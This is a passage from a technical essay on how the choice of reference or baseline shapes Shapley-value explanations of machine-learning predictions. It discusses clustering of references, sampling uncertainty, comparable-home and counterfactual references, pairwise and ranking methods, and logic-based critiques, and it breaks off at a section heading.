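A relevant reference group can still have an uninformative average. In Merrick and Taly's clearest example, a model of hourly bicycle rentals predicts 210 rentals for 9 pm on a day in May, against an average of 151. The mean attributions assign 47 rentals of the difference to temperature and only 3 to the hour. But when they compared this prediction with individual references, the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in over 60% of cases.

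The hour's average attribution is only 3 because comparisons with different references cancel out. Against one group of references, which makes up 28% of the data and has an average prediction of 28 rentals, the hour gets +140. Against another, which makes up 11% of the data and has an average prediction of 375, it gets −247. Presumably 9 pm is much busier than the middle of the night and much quieter than rush hour. The average suggests that the hour hardly matters, which would be a bad answer to either comparison.

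To find such patterns, Merrick and Taly compute a pairwise attribution for each reference, then cluster the attributions with k-means, a standard method that sorts items into a fixed number of groups of nearby items. References end up in the same cluster if they give similar attributions, whether or not they are similar in other ways. Averaging the attributions within each cluster then carries less risk that they cancel out.

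They applied this to Adult Income, a dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they chose was highly educated but scored only about 0.06. The table gives the attributions for four of the five features. The attribution for the fifth, age, is never more than 0.04 in either direction.

| Cluster's share of the data | Average score | Marital status | Relationship | Education | Capital gain |
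|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| Whole dataset | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

More than half of the people in the reference group also have low scores, and comparing this person with them explains almost nothing about why this person's score is low. Education's attribution is −0.01 overall, but it is positive against one cluster and strongly negative against another. Two clusters have the same average score of 0.67 for different reasons, so even a question that specifies the references' score can have more than one answer.

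Capital gain, the profit from selling investments, matters a great deal in comparisons with the 4.4% of people whose scores are close to 1. The overall average hides this, while IME's equal weighting exaggerates it, giving capital gain −0.79 and leaving very little for anything else. More than 90% of people in the data, including the person in question, have no capital gain. But IME draws values evenly from the possible range, and these are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference is an unusual person with investment profits.

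Clustering helps an analyst find questions worth asking, but the analyst must still choose among them. The clusters come without descriptions, so someone must look at the people in each one before turning it into a question. Merrick and Taly chose the number of clusters, five, arbitrarily. Fewer would be easier to read, and more would describe the comparisons more precisely. Chen and colleagues instead cluster the references by age and sex, which produces groups that are easy to name, such as older men, but the comparisons within such a group may still cancel out.

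### How many references are enough

With a large reference group, an analyst usually draws a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different attributions. Proposition 1 makes the uncertainty easy to estimate, because each attribution is now an ordinary average. If a feature's pairwise attributions have a standard deviation of s across N sampled references, the 95% confidence interval is

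average ± 1.96 × s / √N.

In the bicycle model, 100 references gave the hour an average of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so an analyst with this sample could not tell whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction on average. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The same formula can include the uncertainty from sampling orders if the estimate for each reference is right on average and the analyst samples orders and references independently. Merrick and Taly know of no proof that KernelSHAP's usual shortcut, which fits a regression to a sample of blends, gives estimates that are right on average.

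Cancellation remains a problem even when the interval is narrow. The interval from the 100 references implies that the single comparisons have a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Adding references makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it does not reduce the spread of the comparisons.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations change between samples of 100 references, a common number in practice. They kept the trained model and the input fixed, ran SHAP five times with a different sample each time, and compared every pair of runs. The table gives their results for one type of neural network on three datasets.

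| Dataset | Inputs explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Inputs where the five runs disagreed on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Their opening example is a German Credit applicant to whom the model assigns a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons, while another lists savings, checking account status and credit history. This is an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features stay in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

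The attributions themselves changed much less than their rankings. When Hwang and colleagues measured the overall distance between two sets of attributions, almost no pair exceeded the level they had set for random variation. Small changes can reorder features with nearly equal shares, so the instability matters most to someone who receives only a short list of reasons. Larger reference groups make the rankings more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, the proportion of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 reference rows to 19% with 1,600. On the small Diabetes dataset, using all the training data as background reduced the disagreement to about zero.

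That last result supports Merrick and Taly's position. An exact calculation that uses all of a specified reference group has only one result. Much of the disagreement between runs comes from estimating that result with too little data, although sampling the blends can add some. On German Credit, which has too many features for the program to score every blend, some disagreement remained even with the full background.

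Hwang and colleagues also distinguish noise in an estimate from a change in what is being estimated. They treat the background as part of what SHAP estimates, so changing its composition changes the correct answer. For example, when k-means reduces the training data to a background of 100 representative points, repeated runs agree closely, but on the attributions for a different reference group than the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features under the k-means background differed from those under the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size.

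This matters because software often selects the references. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, part of the documentation for Amazon's machine-learning service, says that explanations are contrastive and that the choice of baseline is crucial. It suggests comparing a rejected college applicant with others from a similar demographic background. But if the user provides no baseline, the program computes one with k-means or a related method. A user who accepts this default gets an explanation based on a comparison that nobody chose, and its stability from run to run could make it look more trustworthy than it is.

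### Letting the asker choose

Merrick and Taly say that the person who receives the explanation should choose the references, but in their case studies the researchers made every choice. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2021) argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why. He proposes choosing the reference group that leads to the best expected outcome for that person, given their beliefs and preferences.

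Watson illustrates this with two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, whose medical data are identical. Bert is willing to eat less fat but not fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie the reverse. Watson gives them different reference groups. Bert's attributions are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, and Ernie's are 43 and 67. Each patient's explanation supports the diet he would prefer. Both sets of attributions can be correct, since they describe different comparisons, but a patient who sees only his own might think he has learned the main cause of his risk.

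A more troubling example from Watson involves a 21-year-old Black defendant with one prior offence. He has received a very high score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and is considering whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Watson compares high-risk defendants with 356 others who were also young and had at least one prior offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. This is a sensible comparison for someone asking why his score is so high. It also makes the attributions to race differ more between Black and white defendants than they do with the full dataset. Watson counts this larger difference in the comparison's favour, because it makes bias seem more likely and so raises the expected payoff of suing.

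An explanation can raise someone's hopes of winning without being better evidence of bias. Anyone who tries enough reference groups and keeps the most favourable one will tend to find support for what they wanted to believe. Merrick and Taly's order of steps guards against this because the asker settles the question before seeing any attributions. Their clustering method lacks this protection because it forms the groups from the attributions. An analyst who finds an interesting cluster could redefine it by the people's features, then check whether the pattern also holds for references not used in the clustering.

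## The view that the reference should be a similar individual

A reference group can fit the question but have little in common with the person asking it. For example, most of a lender's accepted applicants may be homeowners who are older and richer than a particular rejected applicant. Some researchers therefore choose references for each input from the cases most similar to it. On Lipton's difference model, whatever two cases share cannot explain the contrast between them, so a similar reference leaves fewer differences to consider.

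### Comparable homes

Xu and colleagues, who developed their method at the property company Zillow, borrow the idea from home valuation. In a comparative market analysis, an appraiser finds a similar home that sold recently and adjusts its sale price for differences in size, location, condition and date of sale. Xu and colleagues do something similar with a model's scores. They pick one reference home, compute the pairwise attribution against it and call the results Pairwise Shapley Values. They try three ways of picking the reference:

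- Random: any home in the background data, as a control.
- Similar: the closest home on a general measure of distance, which requires no knowledge of the housing market.
- Comparable: a home that is close on the features experts consider most important, such as location and size. A chemist could likewise match two molecules on their backbone to study the groups attached to it.

Their main test uses home sales in King County, Washington. They trained a model on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and explained its predictions for December 2023. One of these homes has 1,360 square feet, and three methods give very different figures for the effect of its size:

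| Method | What the home is compared with | Effect of size on the predicted price |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | The average prediction | −$97,000 |
| Conditional SHAP | The average prediction | −$316,000 |
| Pairwise | A comparable home with 430 more square feet | −$27,000 |

The two versions of SHAP differ in whether they account for correlations between features when they fill in missing values. Neither version provides a size to compare 1,360 square feet with. The pairwise explanation includes the size of a comparable home, along with a $38,000 increase in price for traffic noise two levels lower than at that home. A homeowner could look up the comparable home and check the differences in size and noise.

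This makes the pairwise figure easier to interpret, but it does not make it a more accurate estimate of the same quantity. The figure is smaller partly because the reference is closer. The analogy with appraisal is also incomplete, because an appraiser starts from a price that somebody paid, whereas both prices in the pairwise explanation are predictions. If the model overvalues both homes by $100,000, the explanation of the gap between them will show no sign of the error.

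### What similarity contributes

As the reference becomes more similar to the input, interactions shrink faster than the score gap, which is a clear mathematical advantage. The table compares house A, which has 4 rooms and grade 3, with house D and with a house halfway between them. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

| Reference | Score gap | Part due to the interaction of the two differences | What rooms add, depending on the order |
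|---|---|---|---|
| House D: 2 rooms, grade 1 | 110 | 20 | 30 or 50 |
| 3 rooms, grade 2 | 60 | 5 | 20 or 25 |

Halving both differences cuts the interaction to a quarter. The order of the features then matters less, and so does the choice of Shapley's rule over some other way of dividing the interaction.

Xu and colleagues go further and say that matching on important features eliminates complex interactions. Matching does remove the matched features from the list of reasons, but the features that still differ can interact with each other, and a matched feature can still change their effects, just as the value of two extra rooms depended on the grade the houses shared.

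Similarity may also fail to settle which reference to use. Suppose houses B and C are both close to house A, but B has two fewer rooms and C has a grade two points lower. Comparing A with B attributes the whole gap to rooms, while comparing A with C attributes it all to grade. To say which house is more similar to A, the analyst must decide how many rooms equal one grade point, and this decision determines the explanation.

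Choosing which features to match affects the explanation even more directly, because a feature that always matches can never receive a share of the difference. If the comparable home must be on the same street, a noisy road that lowers every price there will not appear in the explanation. That is fine for an owner who wants to know why the house next door is worth more, but it would mislead one who wants to know why their own house is worth so little.

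Xu and colleagues claim that their results are robust to how they choose the pairs. To test this, they divided the share for size by the difference in square feet for 500 pairs of homes. The averages were $190.50 per square foot for random pairs, $188.91 for similar pairs and $188.96 for comparable pairs. They report no significant differences between the three distributions, but their table of test results lists p-values of 0.00041 for random against comparable pairs and 0.00016 for random against similar pairs. Both are far below the 0.01 they mention when calling other differences significant.

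The averages are within 1% of each other, so the differences are probably too small to matter in practice. But if random pairs give nearly the same result, similarity contributes little to that result. The comparison also concerns distributions over many pairs, which can agree even if a second comparable home would give an individual owner a very different explanation.

Some of their other tests favour pairwise attributions by construction. In one, they changed only the size of 500 homes, in steps of 50 square feet up to 250 in either direction, and checked whether the attribution to size changed by as much as the predicted price. The pairwise method always passed because it must give the whole gap to the only feature that differs. Marginal SHAP, and especially conditional SHAP, gave part of the change to other features, so the test does show that the standard methods do badly on this kind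 of question.

They also measured how often the shares had the expected sign, which they call the monotonicity rate. More square feet or a higher grade should raise the price, more traffic noise should lower it, and a feature with the same value in both homes should get a share of zero. The pairwise methods had the highest rates for all three features. In a further analysis, the shares generally agreed better with the expected direction when the two homes were more similar.

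Part of this advantage is also automatic, because pairwise attributions always give zero to features with equal values. For the standard methods, Xu and colleagues subtracted one home's SHAP values from the other's, which can give a feature the wrong sign even when the model behaves correctly. Suppose the background is a single house with 12 rooms and grade 1. Rooms then get −160 for house A and −150 for house D, a difference of −10. This suggests that A's two extra rooms lower its price, but the house formula never lowers a price when a room is added.

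A wrong sign in a pairwise attribution is more informative, because it means that improving the feature lowered the model's score for at least one blended input. The monotonicity rate is therefore a useful check on the model. It is not evidence that homeowners understand the explanations, which Xu and colleagues did not test on users.

The method takes 0.08 seconds per explanation, compared with 1.83 seconds for marginal SHAP. Replacing missing features with zeros also took 0.08 seconds, so the speed comes from using a single reference, whether or not it is similar. Finding a good reference may be harder than computing the attribution. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual homes may have no suitable match, and the same problem arises with sparse data or many features.

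### Neighbours who received the other decision

The person in the data most similar to a rejected loan applicant may be someone else the lender rejected. Comparing the two would explain a small difference in score but not the rejection. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, by Emanuele Albini and three colleagues at J.P. Morgan, therefore requires the references to be similar inputs that received the opposite decision.

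The idea combines attributions with counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of an input that would receive a different decision. For example, a lender might have approved an applicant's loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Albini and colleagues argue that people given only one counterfactual may prefer to change something else, while a long list can be too much to take in. Their method, CF-SHAP, averages the pairwise attributions over a set of counterfactuals, so the applicant receives one number per feature.

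In their experiments, the counterfactuals are the 100 nearest people in the training data for whom the model made the other decision. They compare this background with three others:

- the whole training set, including people with the same decision;
- everyone whose actual outcome was different, whatever the model predicted;
- everyone for whom the model predicted the other outcome.

These three references stay the same for every applicant. The last one, for instance, explains how a rejected applicant differs from accepted applicants in general. It would compare an applicant who has new accounts and no mortgage with homeowners who have had accounts for decades. CF-SHAP instead compares her mainly with accepted applicants in a similar position.

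If the references score close to the cut-off, the attributions also sum to roughly the distance between the applicant's score and the cut-off. However, linearity no longer holds across models. The axiom requires a fixed reference, but the people just across the boundary for one model may not be just across it for another. Adding the CF-SHAP attributions for two models therefore need not give those for the combined model. Albini and colleagues accept this as a consequence of fitting the explanation to the individual.

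An attribution alone doesn't tell the applicant which way to change a feature. Two people could both lose points for their number of credit accounts, one for having too few and the other for having too many. CF-SHAP therefore adds a derived trend for each feature:

trendᵢ = sign(average of feature i among the references − xᵢ)

A plus means the applicant should raise the feature to get closer to the references, and a minus means she should lower it. Because the trend uses an average, it can mislead when the references lie on both sides of the applicant's value. If an applicant has 5 accounts and half of her references have 2 while the other half have 9, the average is 5.5. The trend is then a plus, although a sixth account might not help.

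### A simulated applicant

Albini and colleagues judge explanations by how cheaply someone who follows them could reverse the decision. They call this counterfactual-ability and compute it with a simulated applicant, who does the following:

1. She picks up to k features with the largest shares, considering only features that count against her.
2. She moves all of them in the directions of their trends, dividing her effort among them either in proportion to their shares or at random, until the model's decision changes.
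3. She measures each move in percentiles of the training data and adds them up. Raising her income from the 40th to the 55th percentile costs 0.15.

Counterfactual-ability is minus this cost, or minus infinity if the decision never changes. Infinite values make averages useless, so Albini and colleagues report the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP has higher counterfactual-ability than another method, minus the percentage in which it has lower. If there are no ties, a difference of 6 percentage points means that CF-SHAP is higher in 53% of cases and lower in 47%.

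The table compares CF-SHAP with the strongest alternative, which uses every case for which the model predicted the other outcome. The results cover up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset. HELOC contains applications for credit secured on a home, and the wine data are about quality ratings.

| Dataset | Nearest references used | 1 feature may change | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features |
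|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 100 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −6.4 | −18.1 | −26.7 | −31.7 |
| Lending Club | 100 | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −13.8 | −5.0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Wine quality | 100 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
| Wine quality | 1 | −0.4 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

Albini and colleagues conclude that CF-SHAP beats the alternatives on all three datasets. With 100 references, it does when the applicant may change two or more features. When she may change only one, CF-SHAP loses on both credit datasets. Many of its gains are modest.

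The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods either. CF-SHAP's simulated applicants follow directions computed for each of them individually, while applicants using the other methods all follow the same directions, based on how each feature correlates with the outcome in the training data. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions.

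The results for a single reference are also relevant to the Zillow proposal. On HELOC, using one nearest neighbour as the reference does much worse than using 100, and the gap widens as the number of features grows. Albini and colleagues suggest that too few references poorly represent where the model's decision changes. With 1,000 references, however, the score on the wine data falls to −37.0 when five features may change, perhaps because 1,000 wines from a training set of 3,428 are no longer close neighbours. The best number of references was between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

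This is a reason to prefer a small group when someone wants to reverse a decision. But when the owner of house B asks why house A costs more, it doesn't justify replacing house B with a group, because house B is the only reference in the question.

The simulation relies on the large assumption that the applicant can change any feature, including ones a real person could not, without changing the others. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how real users would respond to an explanation.

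### Later work on counterfactual references

Attribution is useful even when a counterfactual already shows what changed, because it shows how much each change affects the score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical applications, makes this argument for images. A picture of the differences between an image and its counterfactual highlights every change, including small artefacts from generating the counterfactual that hardly affect the model. Using the counterfactual as the baseline for a method such as Integrated Gradients weights the changes by their effect on the score. A list of differences between two loan applicants has the same weakness as the picture, since a large difference may be in a feature that the model almost ignores.

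*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) accepts counterfactuals as references but objects to how Shapley values divide interactions. Between houses A and D, the interaction was worth 20, and each feature received half. *Aumann-SHAP* argues that such equal splits ignore how the model behaves in the region between the two inputs, and proposes accounting for it. This should make no difference for the house formula, because the two features enter the interaction in the same way. It could matter for a model in which one feature multiplies the square of another, where Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients also disagreed.

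Two other papers combine Shapley values with counterfactuals outside feature attribution. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between an observed and a counterfactual return among the time steps that led to it. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) uses counterfactuals to explain the Shapley values of people who contribute data.

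### Models that compare two items directly

All these methods assume that the model scores each input separately. Some models instead take two items, x and r, and predict which one wins. Their output g(x, r) is positive when x is predicted to win, and swapping the items flips its sign. A score gap, g(x, r) = f(x) − f(r), is a special case, but it puts all items in a single order, so it can't represent rock, paper, scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other.

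Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) propose PREF-SHAP, a method for such models, in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*. To compute the payoff of a group of features, they keep both items' values for those features, fill in the rest of each item from the data and average the model's output. This gives one share per feature. Treating the pair as one long input and applying ordinary SHAP would give two shares per feature, and the explanation could depend on which item comes first.

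When the model scores items separately, PREF-SHAP's payoff is one item's SHAP payoff minus the other's. It therefore has the drawbacks of subtraction and can credit a feature that has the same value in both items. PREF-SHAP has an advantage only for preferences that scores cannot represent.

Hu and colleagues tested PREF-SHAP on several such datasets. For 60,000 Pokémon battles, a model that compares pairs predicted the winner somewhat better than one that scores each Pokémon, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.82 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). PREF-SHAP identified both type and speed as important, while subtracting SHAP values for the scoring model identified only type. In contests between chameleons, PREF-SHAP suggested that having a larger jaw than the opponent was a disadvantage, which an earlier analysis had missed. But there were only 106 contests, which left about 11 to test each model.

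The tennis results deserve even more caution. Hu and colleagues explain Novak Djokovic's losses and find him weaker against shorter players, on clay and indoors. The model behind this explanation has an AUC of only 0.58, so we may learn little about Djokovic from it.

### Why one item ranks above another

Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShaRP* that explaining scores is not enough when the question is about positions in a ranking, because a change in score does not always change the rank. In a ranking of 189 computer science departments, for example, interdisciplinary research contributes most to Texas A&M's score, but systems research contributes most to its rank.

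Pliatsika and colleagues explain why one item ranks above another by using the lower-ranked item as the reference and each blend's rank instead of its score. In their data, Georgia Tech is fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford has higher values for AI, theory and interdisciplinary research. Georgia Tech leads only in systems, with 7.8 against 5.4, and in the explanation this lead improves its rank by 5 places.

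The shares sum to half of the difference in rank, whereas pairwise attributions of a score gap would sum to the whole gap. This is because Pliatsika and colleagues measure each outcome relative to the average of the two. For neighbours in the ranking, the shares therefore sum to half a place. Since systems contributes 5 places, the other areas must contribute about −4.5, so the one-place gap is the net result of much larger opposing effects.

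An item's rank also depends on the other items in the list. Suppose house A costs $50,000 more than house B and ranks one place above it by price. If ten houses with prices between theirs were added, A would rank eleven places above B, but the price gap and its explanation would stay the same. An explanation of rank can change even if neither item nor the scoring model has changed. *RankSHAP* (2024) attributes the order of a whole list to features, which doesn't tell a particular candidate why someone else ranked higher.

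## The view that the attributions do not answer the question

The views so far differ on which reference to use. Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing the right reference would be enough. They start from three reasons for wanting explanations, taken from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who study the law and ethics of automated decisions. Explaining a decision can respect a person's dignity, show them how to get a different result, or help others debate whether the model's rules are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are poorly suited to all three. Some of their arguments apply only to comparisons with the average score, while others apply to any reference.

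### When the foil is an average

No house on house A's street is worth 100, the street's average price. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible input with the average score. Anyone who understands the situation would then never have expected that score, so it is an odd comparison for a question prompted by surprise. Using house D as the reference avoids this objection, because D exists and its owner may well ask about it. Kumar and colleagues still object that the blended inputs may be unrealistic.

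Kumar and colleagues also give the example of a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. The average score is zero while any feature is missing, so only the last feature added changes it. Each feature is last equally often, so all features get the same share, whatever their values. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative here as an equal split among all contributing features would be for a linear model. This example, too, is a much weaker objection when a single reference is used.

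With two features whose values are 10 and 1, the score is 10 and each feature gets 5. Comparisons with single references look different:

| Reference | Reference's score | Share of the feature with value 10 | Share of the feature with value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| (−10, 1) | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| (10, −1) | −10 | 0 | 20 |

The equal split against (0, 0) is reasonable, because neither feature raises the score while the other is zero. It doesn't matter that 10 is larger than 1, since the two features may be in different units. Against (1, 1), only the first feature differs, so it gets the whole gap.

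Averaging can also produce an equal split from very unequal comparisons. Suppose the data consist of the four inputs that combine 10 or −10 with 1 or −1. The last two rows of the table show two of the comparisons, and the other two attribute zero to both features. The average is again 5 and 5, although no single comparison gives that result.

### Choosing among causes

Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over the orders in which features join, which remains necessary even with a single reference. They treat each change in the payoff as a small contrastive explanation. A Shapley value averages all of these explanations, whereas people asked to explain something select a few contrasts that matter.

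Kumar and colleagues give the example of the long-winged beetle, for which people prefer to cite the temperature rather than either mutation. They consider this preference "fundamentally at odds" with dividing the outcome among all three causes. To test this, suppose a model gives a score of 1 to a beetle that lives at the right temperature and has at least one mutation, and 0 to any other beetle. In every row of the table, the long-winged beetle lives at the right temperature and the reference beetle does not.

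| Long-winged beetle has | Reference beetle has | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations | Neither mutation | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Both mutations | Both mutations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation 1 | Neither mutation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

In the first row, the temperature gets 2/3 because it completes the requirements in every order except the two in which it comes first. The second row gives the answer people prefer, because its reference shares both mutations and differs only in temperature. Choosing a good reference can therefore help select which factors get credit.

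The attribution answers only part of the question. In the third row, it gives the temperature and the mutation equal shares. Equal shares are fair when comparing these two beetles, since the long-winged one needed both, but they don't show that another mutation could have replaced this one, which is what sets the temperature apart.

The last row is more awkward because the attribution gives all three features a share, even though both beetles have a mutation that works. A biologist would say that only the temperature explains the difference. Lipton's difference model gives the same answer if mutation 2 counts as the counterpart of mutation 1. An analyst could avoid the mismatch by replacing the two mutation features with one that records whether the beetle has either mutation. The temperature would then get the whole gap. Choosing the reference is therefore not enough if the features separate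 things that the asker considers equivalent.

### From shares to actions

Someone who receives a low score often wants to know how to raise it. Kumar and colleagues observe that Shapley values don't correspond to specific actions, even if the reference has a desirable score. A feature's Shapley value is an average of contributions, and the effect of changing that feature alone is only one of them.

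In the comparison of houses A and D, for example, rooms get 40, but changing only the rooms moves the price by 30 or 50. The owner of house D, which is worth 50, might still read the shares as forecasts:

| Change to house D | Price if the share were a forecast | Price according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A's rooms | 90 | 80 |
| A's grade | 120 | 110 |

If she wants a price of 100, she would correctly conclude from the shares that a better grade is enough and more rooms are not. But she would wrongly conclude that adding rooms is enough to reach 85, and that a better grade is enough to reach 115.

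A defender of Shapley values can reply that no set of shares could both match the effects of single changes and sum to the gap, because those effects add up to a different total. This is a good defence of the shares as a way to divide the gap, but a defender who gives it concedes that they do not answer the owner's question about building work. The analyst can easily answer that question by running the model on the altered house.

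Shares can also mislead people about whether raising a feature would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has a score of 2, so the feature gets an attribution of 2. She might see that her value is above average and contributes positively, and conclude that a higher value would raise her score further. But 2 is the highest score the model can give, and raising x to 2 would lower her score to 1.

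A single reference does not determine the direction. Her feature gets a share of 1 against a reference with x = 0 and a share of 4 against one with x = 3. Both shares are positive, although her value of x is above the first reference and below the second.

For a person with x = 3, a reference with x = 1 is more helpful. The share is −4, and moving to the reference's value would gain exactly 4 points. She needs to see that value as well as the share, because continuing past it to −1 would return her to her original score. For this reason, CF-SHAP adds a direction to each share. When several features interact, even moving in the right direction does not guarantee the expected gain, as in the case of house D.

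The third purpose is to judge the model. A developer may want to know whether a feature contains a data error, or whether the model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might prompt an investigation, but doubt that they directly answer either question. A different reference would change which difference in scores is explained, but the developer would still have to find out whether the model has good reason to treat the two inputs differently.

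### Naming the changes that would reverse a decision

Counterfactual explanations offer a more direct answer to people who want a different outcome. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines such an explanation as a set of features that reverses the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are.

They argue that this explains decisions better than importance weights, their term for methods such as SHAP. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that her income and the loan amount were the most important features. She still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough to get the loan, whether she would have to change both, or whether even that would fail.

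The same problem arises if a buyer will consider house D only if its price reaches a certain target. The table shows which of A's features would raise D's price to that target. The last column gives the Shapley values for the decision, which is 1 if the price reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

| Target price | Changes that are enough | Shares of the price gap: rooms, grade | Shares of the decision: rooms, grade |
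|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Rooms alone, or grade alone | 40, 70 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 100 | Grade alone | 40, 70 | 0, 1 |
| 120 | Only both together | 40, 70 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The shares of the price gap are the same for every target, because the target is not used to calculate them. For a target of 100, rooms still get more than a third of the gap, although adding them does not change the decision. Computing shares of the decision instead of the price gap corrects that row, but it gives the first and last rows the same shares, even though the owner can choose between two improvements in the first and has to make both in the last. Choosing a better reference would not help, because all three rows compare the same two houses.

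A decision may also depend on more than the model's score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a lender might accept an applicant with a fairly high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. An accurate attribution for the predicted risk could therefore fail to explain why the lender refused someone.

These arguments are strong for decisions, but they do not apply to every question about scores. If someone asks why house A is worth 110 more than house D, there is no target to reach. Changing either feature changes the price, so a list of sufficient changes would name both features but not their relative importance. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not present their argument as a case against importance weights, which they say were not designed to explain decisions.

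Counterfactual explanations also require users to choose reference values. In one example, a system flags a credit card transaction made abroad in a spending category unusual for the cardholder, such as casinos. An analyst can test whether the location explains the flag by replacing it with the cardholder's home country, and test the category by replacing it with the cardholder's most common one. Either change might remove the flag, so there could be two correct explanations. With different replacement values, there might be only one, or none.

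### Features that logic rules out

A more sweeping objection comes from researchers who use formal logic to explain models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead even if the analyst computes them exactly. Their standard rests on two definitions:

- An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the model's output as long as they keep their current values, whatever values the other features take. It must contain no feature that it could do without.
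- A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the output if they take other values while the rest stay fixed. Again, it must contain no unnecessary feature.

The second definition is close to Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition, but it lets the features take any possible value. It is less specific than Lipton's idea of contrast, because any different output can be the foil.

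Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it appears in none. Using contrastive explanations instead gives the same relevant features. They argue that an acceptable measure of importance must give zero to every irrelevant feature and a nonzero value to every relevant one.

A small model shows that Shapley values can fail this test. It has three features, each 0 or 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output equals feature 2, and when feature 1 is 0, the output equals feature 3. Consider the input (1, 0, 1), whose output is 0. The first two features guarantee this output, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But when the reference group is all eight possible inputs, feature 3 has a Shapley value of 1/8.

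The averaging result from Merrick and Taly helps to locate the source of the 1/8:

| Input (1, 0, 1) compared with | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| The four inputs with output 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| The four inputs with output 1 | −3/8 | −5/8 | 0 |

All of feature 3's attribution comes from comparisons with inputs that have the same output as the input being explained. If the question is why the output is 0 rather than 1, those inputs are the wrong references, and leaving them out removes the error.

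The same remedy works for a more dramatic example. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a four-feature model whose output is 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0 and feature 1 is irrelevant, yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value, 0.17 compared with −0.12 for each of the others. But every input with an output of 1 also has a zero for feature 1, so feature 1 gets an attribution of zero in a comparison with any of them.

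Marques-Silva and Huang also checked how common such problems are across all 65,534 yes/no models that have four yes/no features and an output that varies. Each model has 16 possible inputs. They emphasise the percentage of models in which a problem occurs for at least one input. Their counts also give the percentage of inputs affected, which is often much lower.

| Problem | Models with at least one such input | Inputs affected |
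|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a value other than zero | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Irrelevant features commonly receive small values, while the worst errors are rare. The figures count every possible model equally, and most possible models look nothing like one trained on data. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that such problems can occur with any number of features above two or three. They prove this by constructing models that have the problems, so the proof does not establish how often the problems occur in trained models.

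### Does the objection apply to a single reference?

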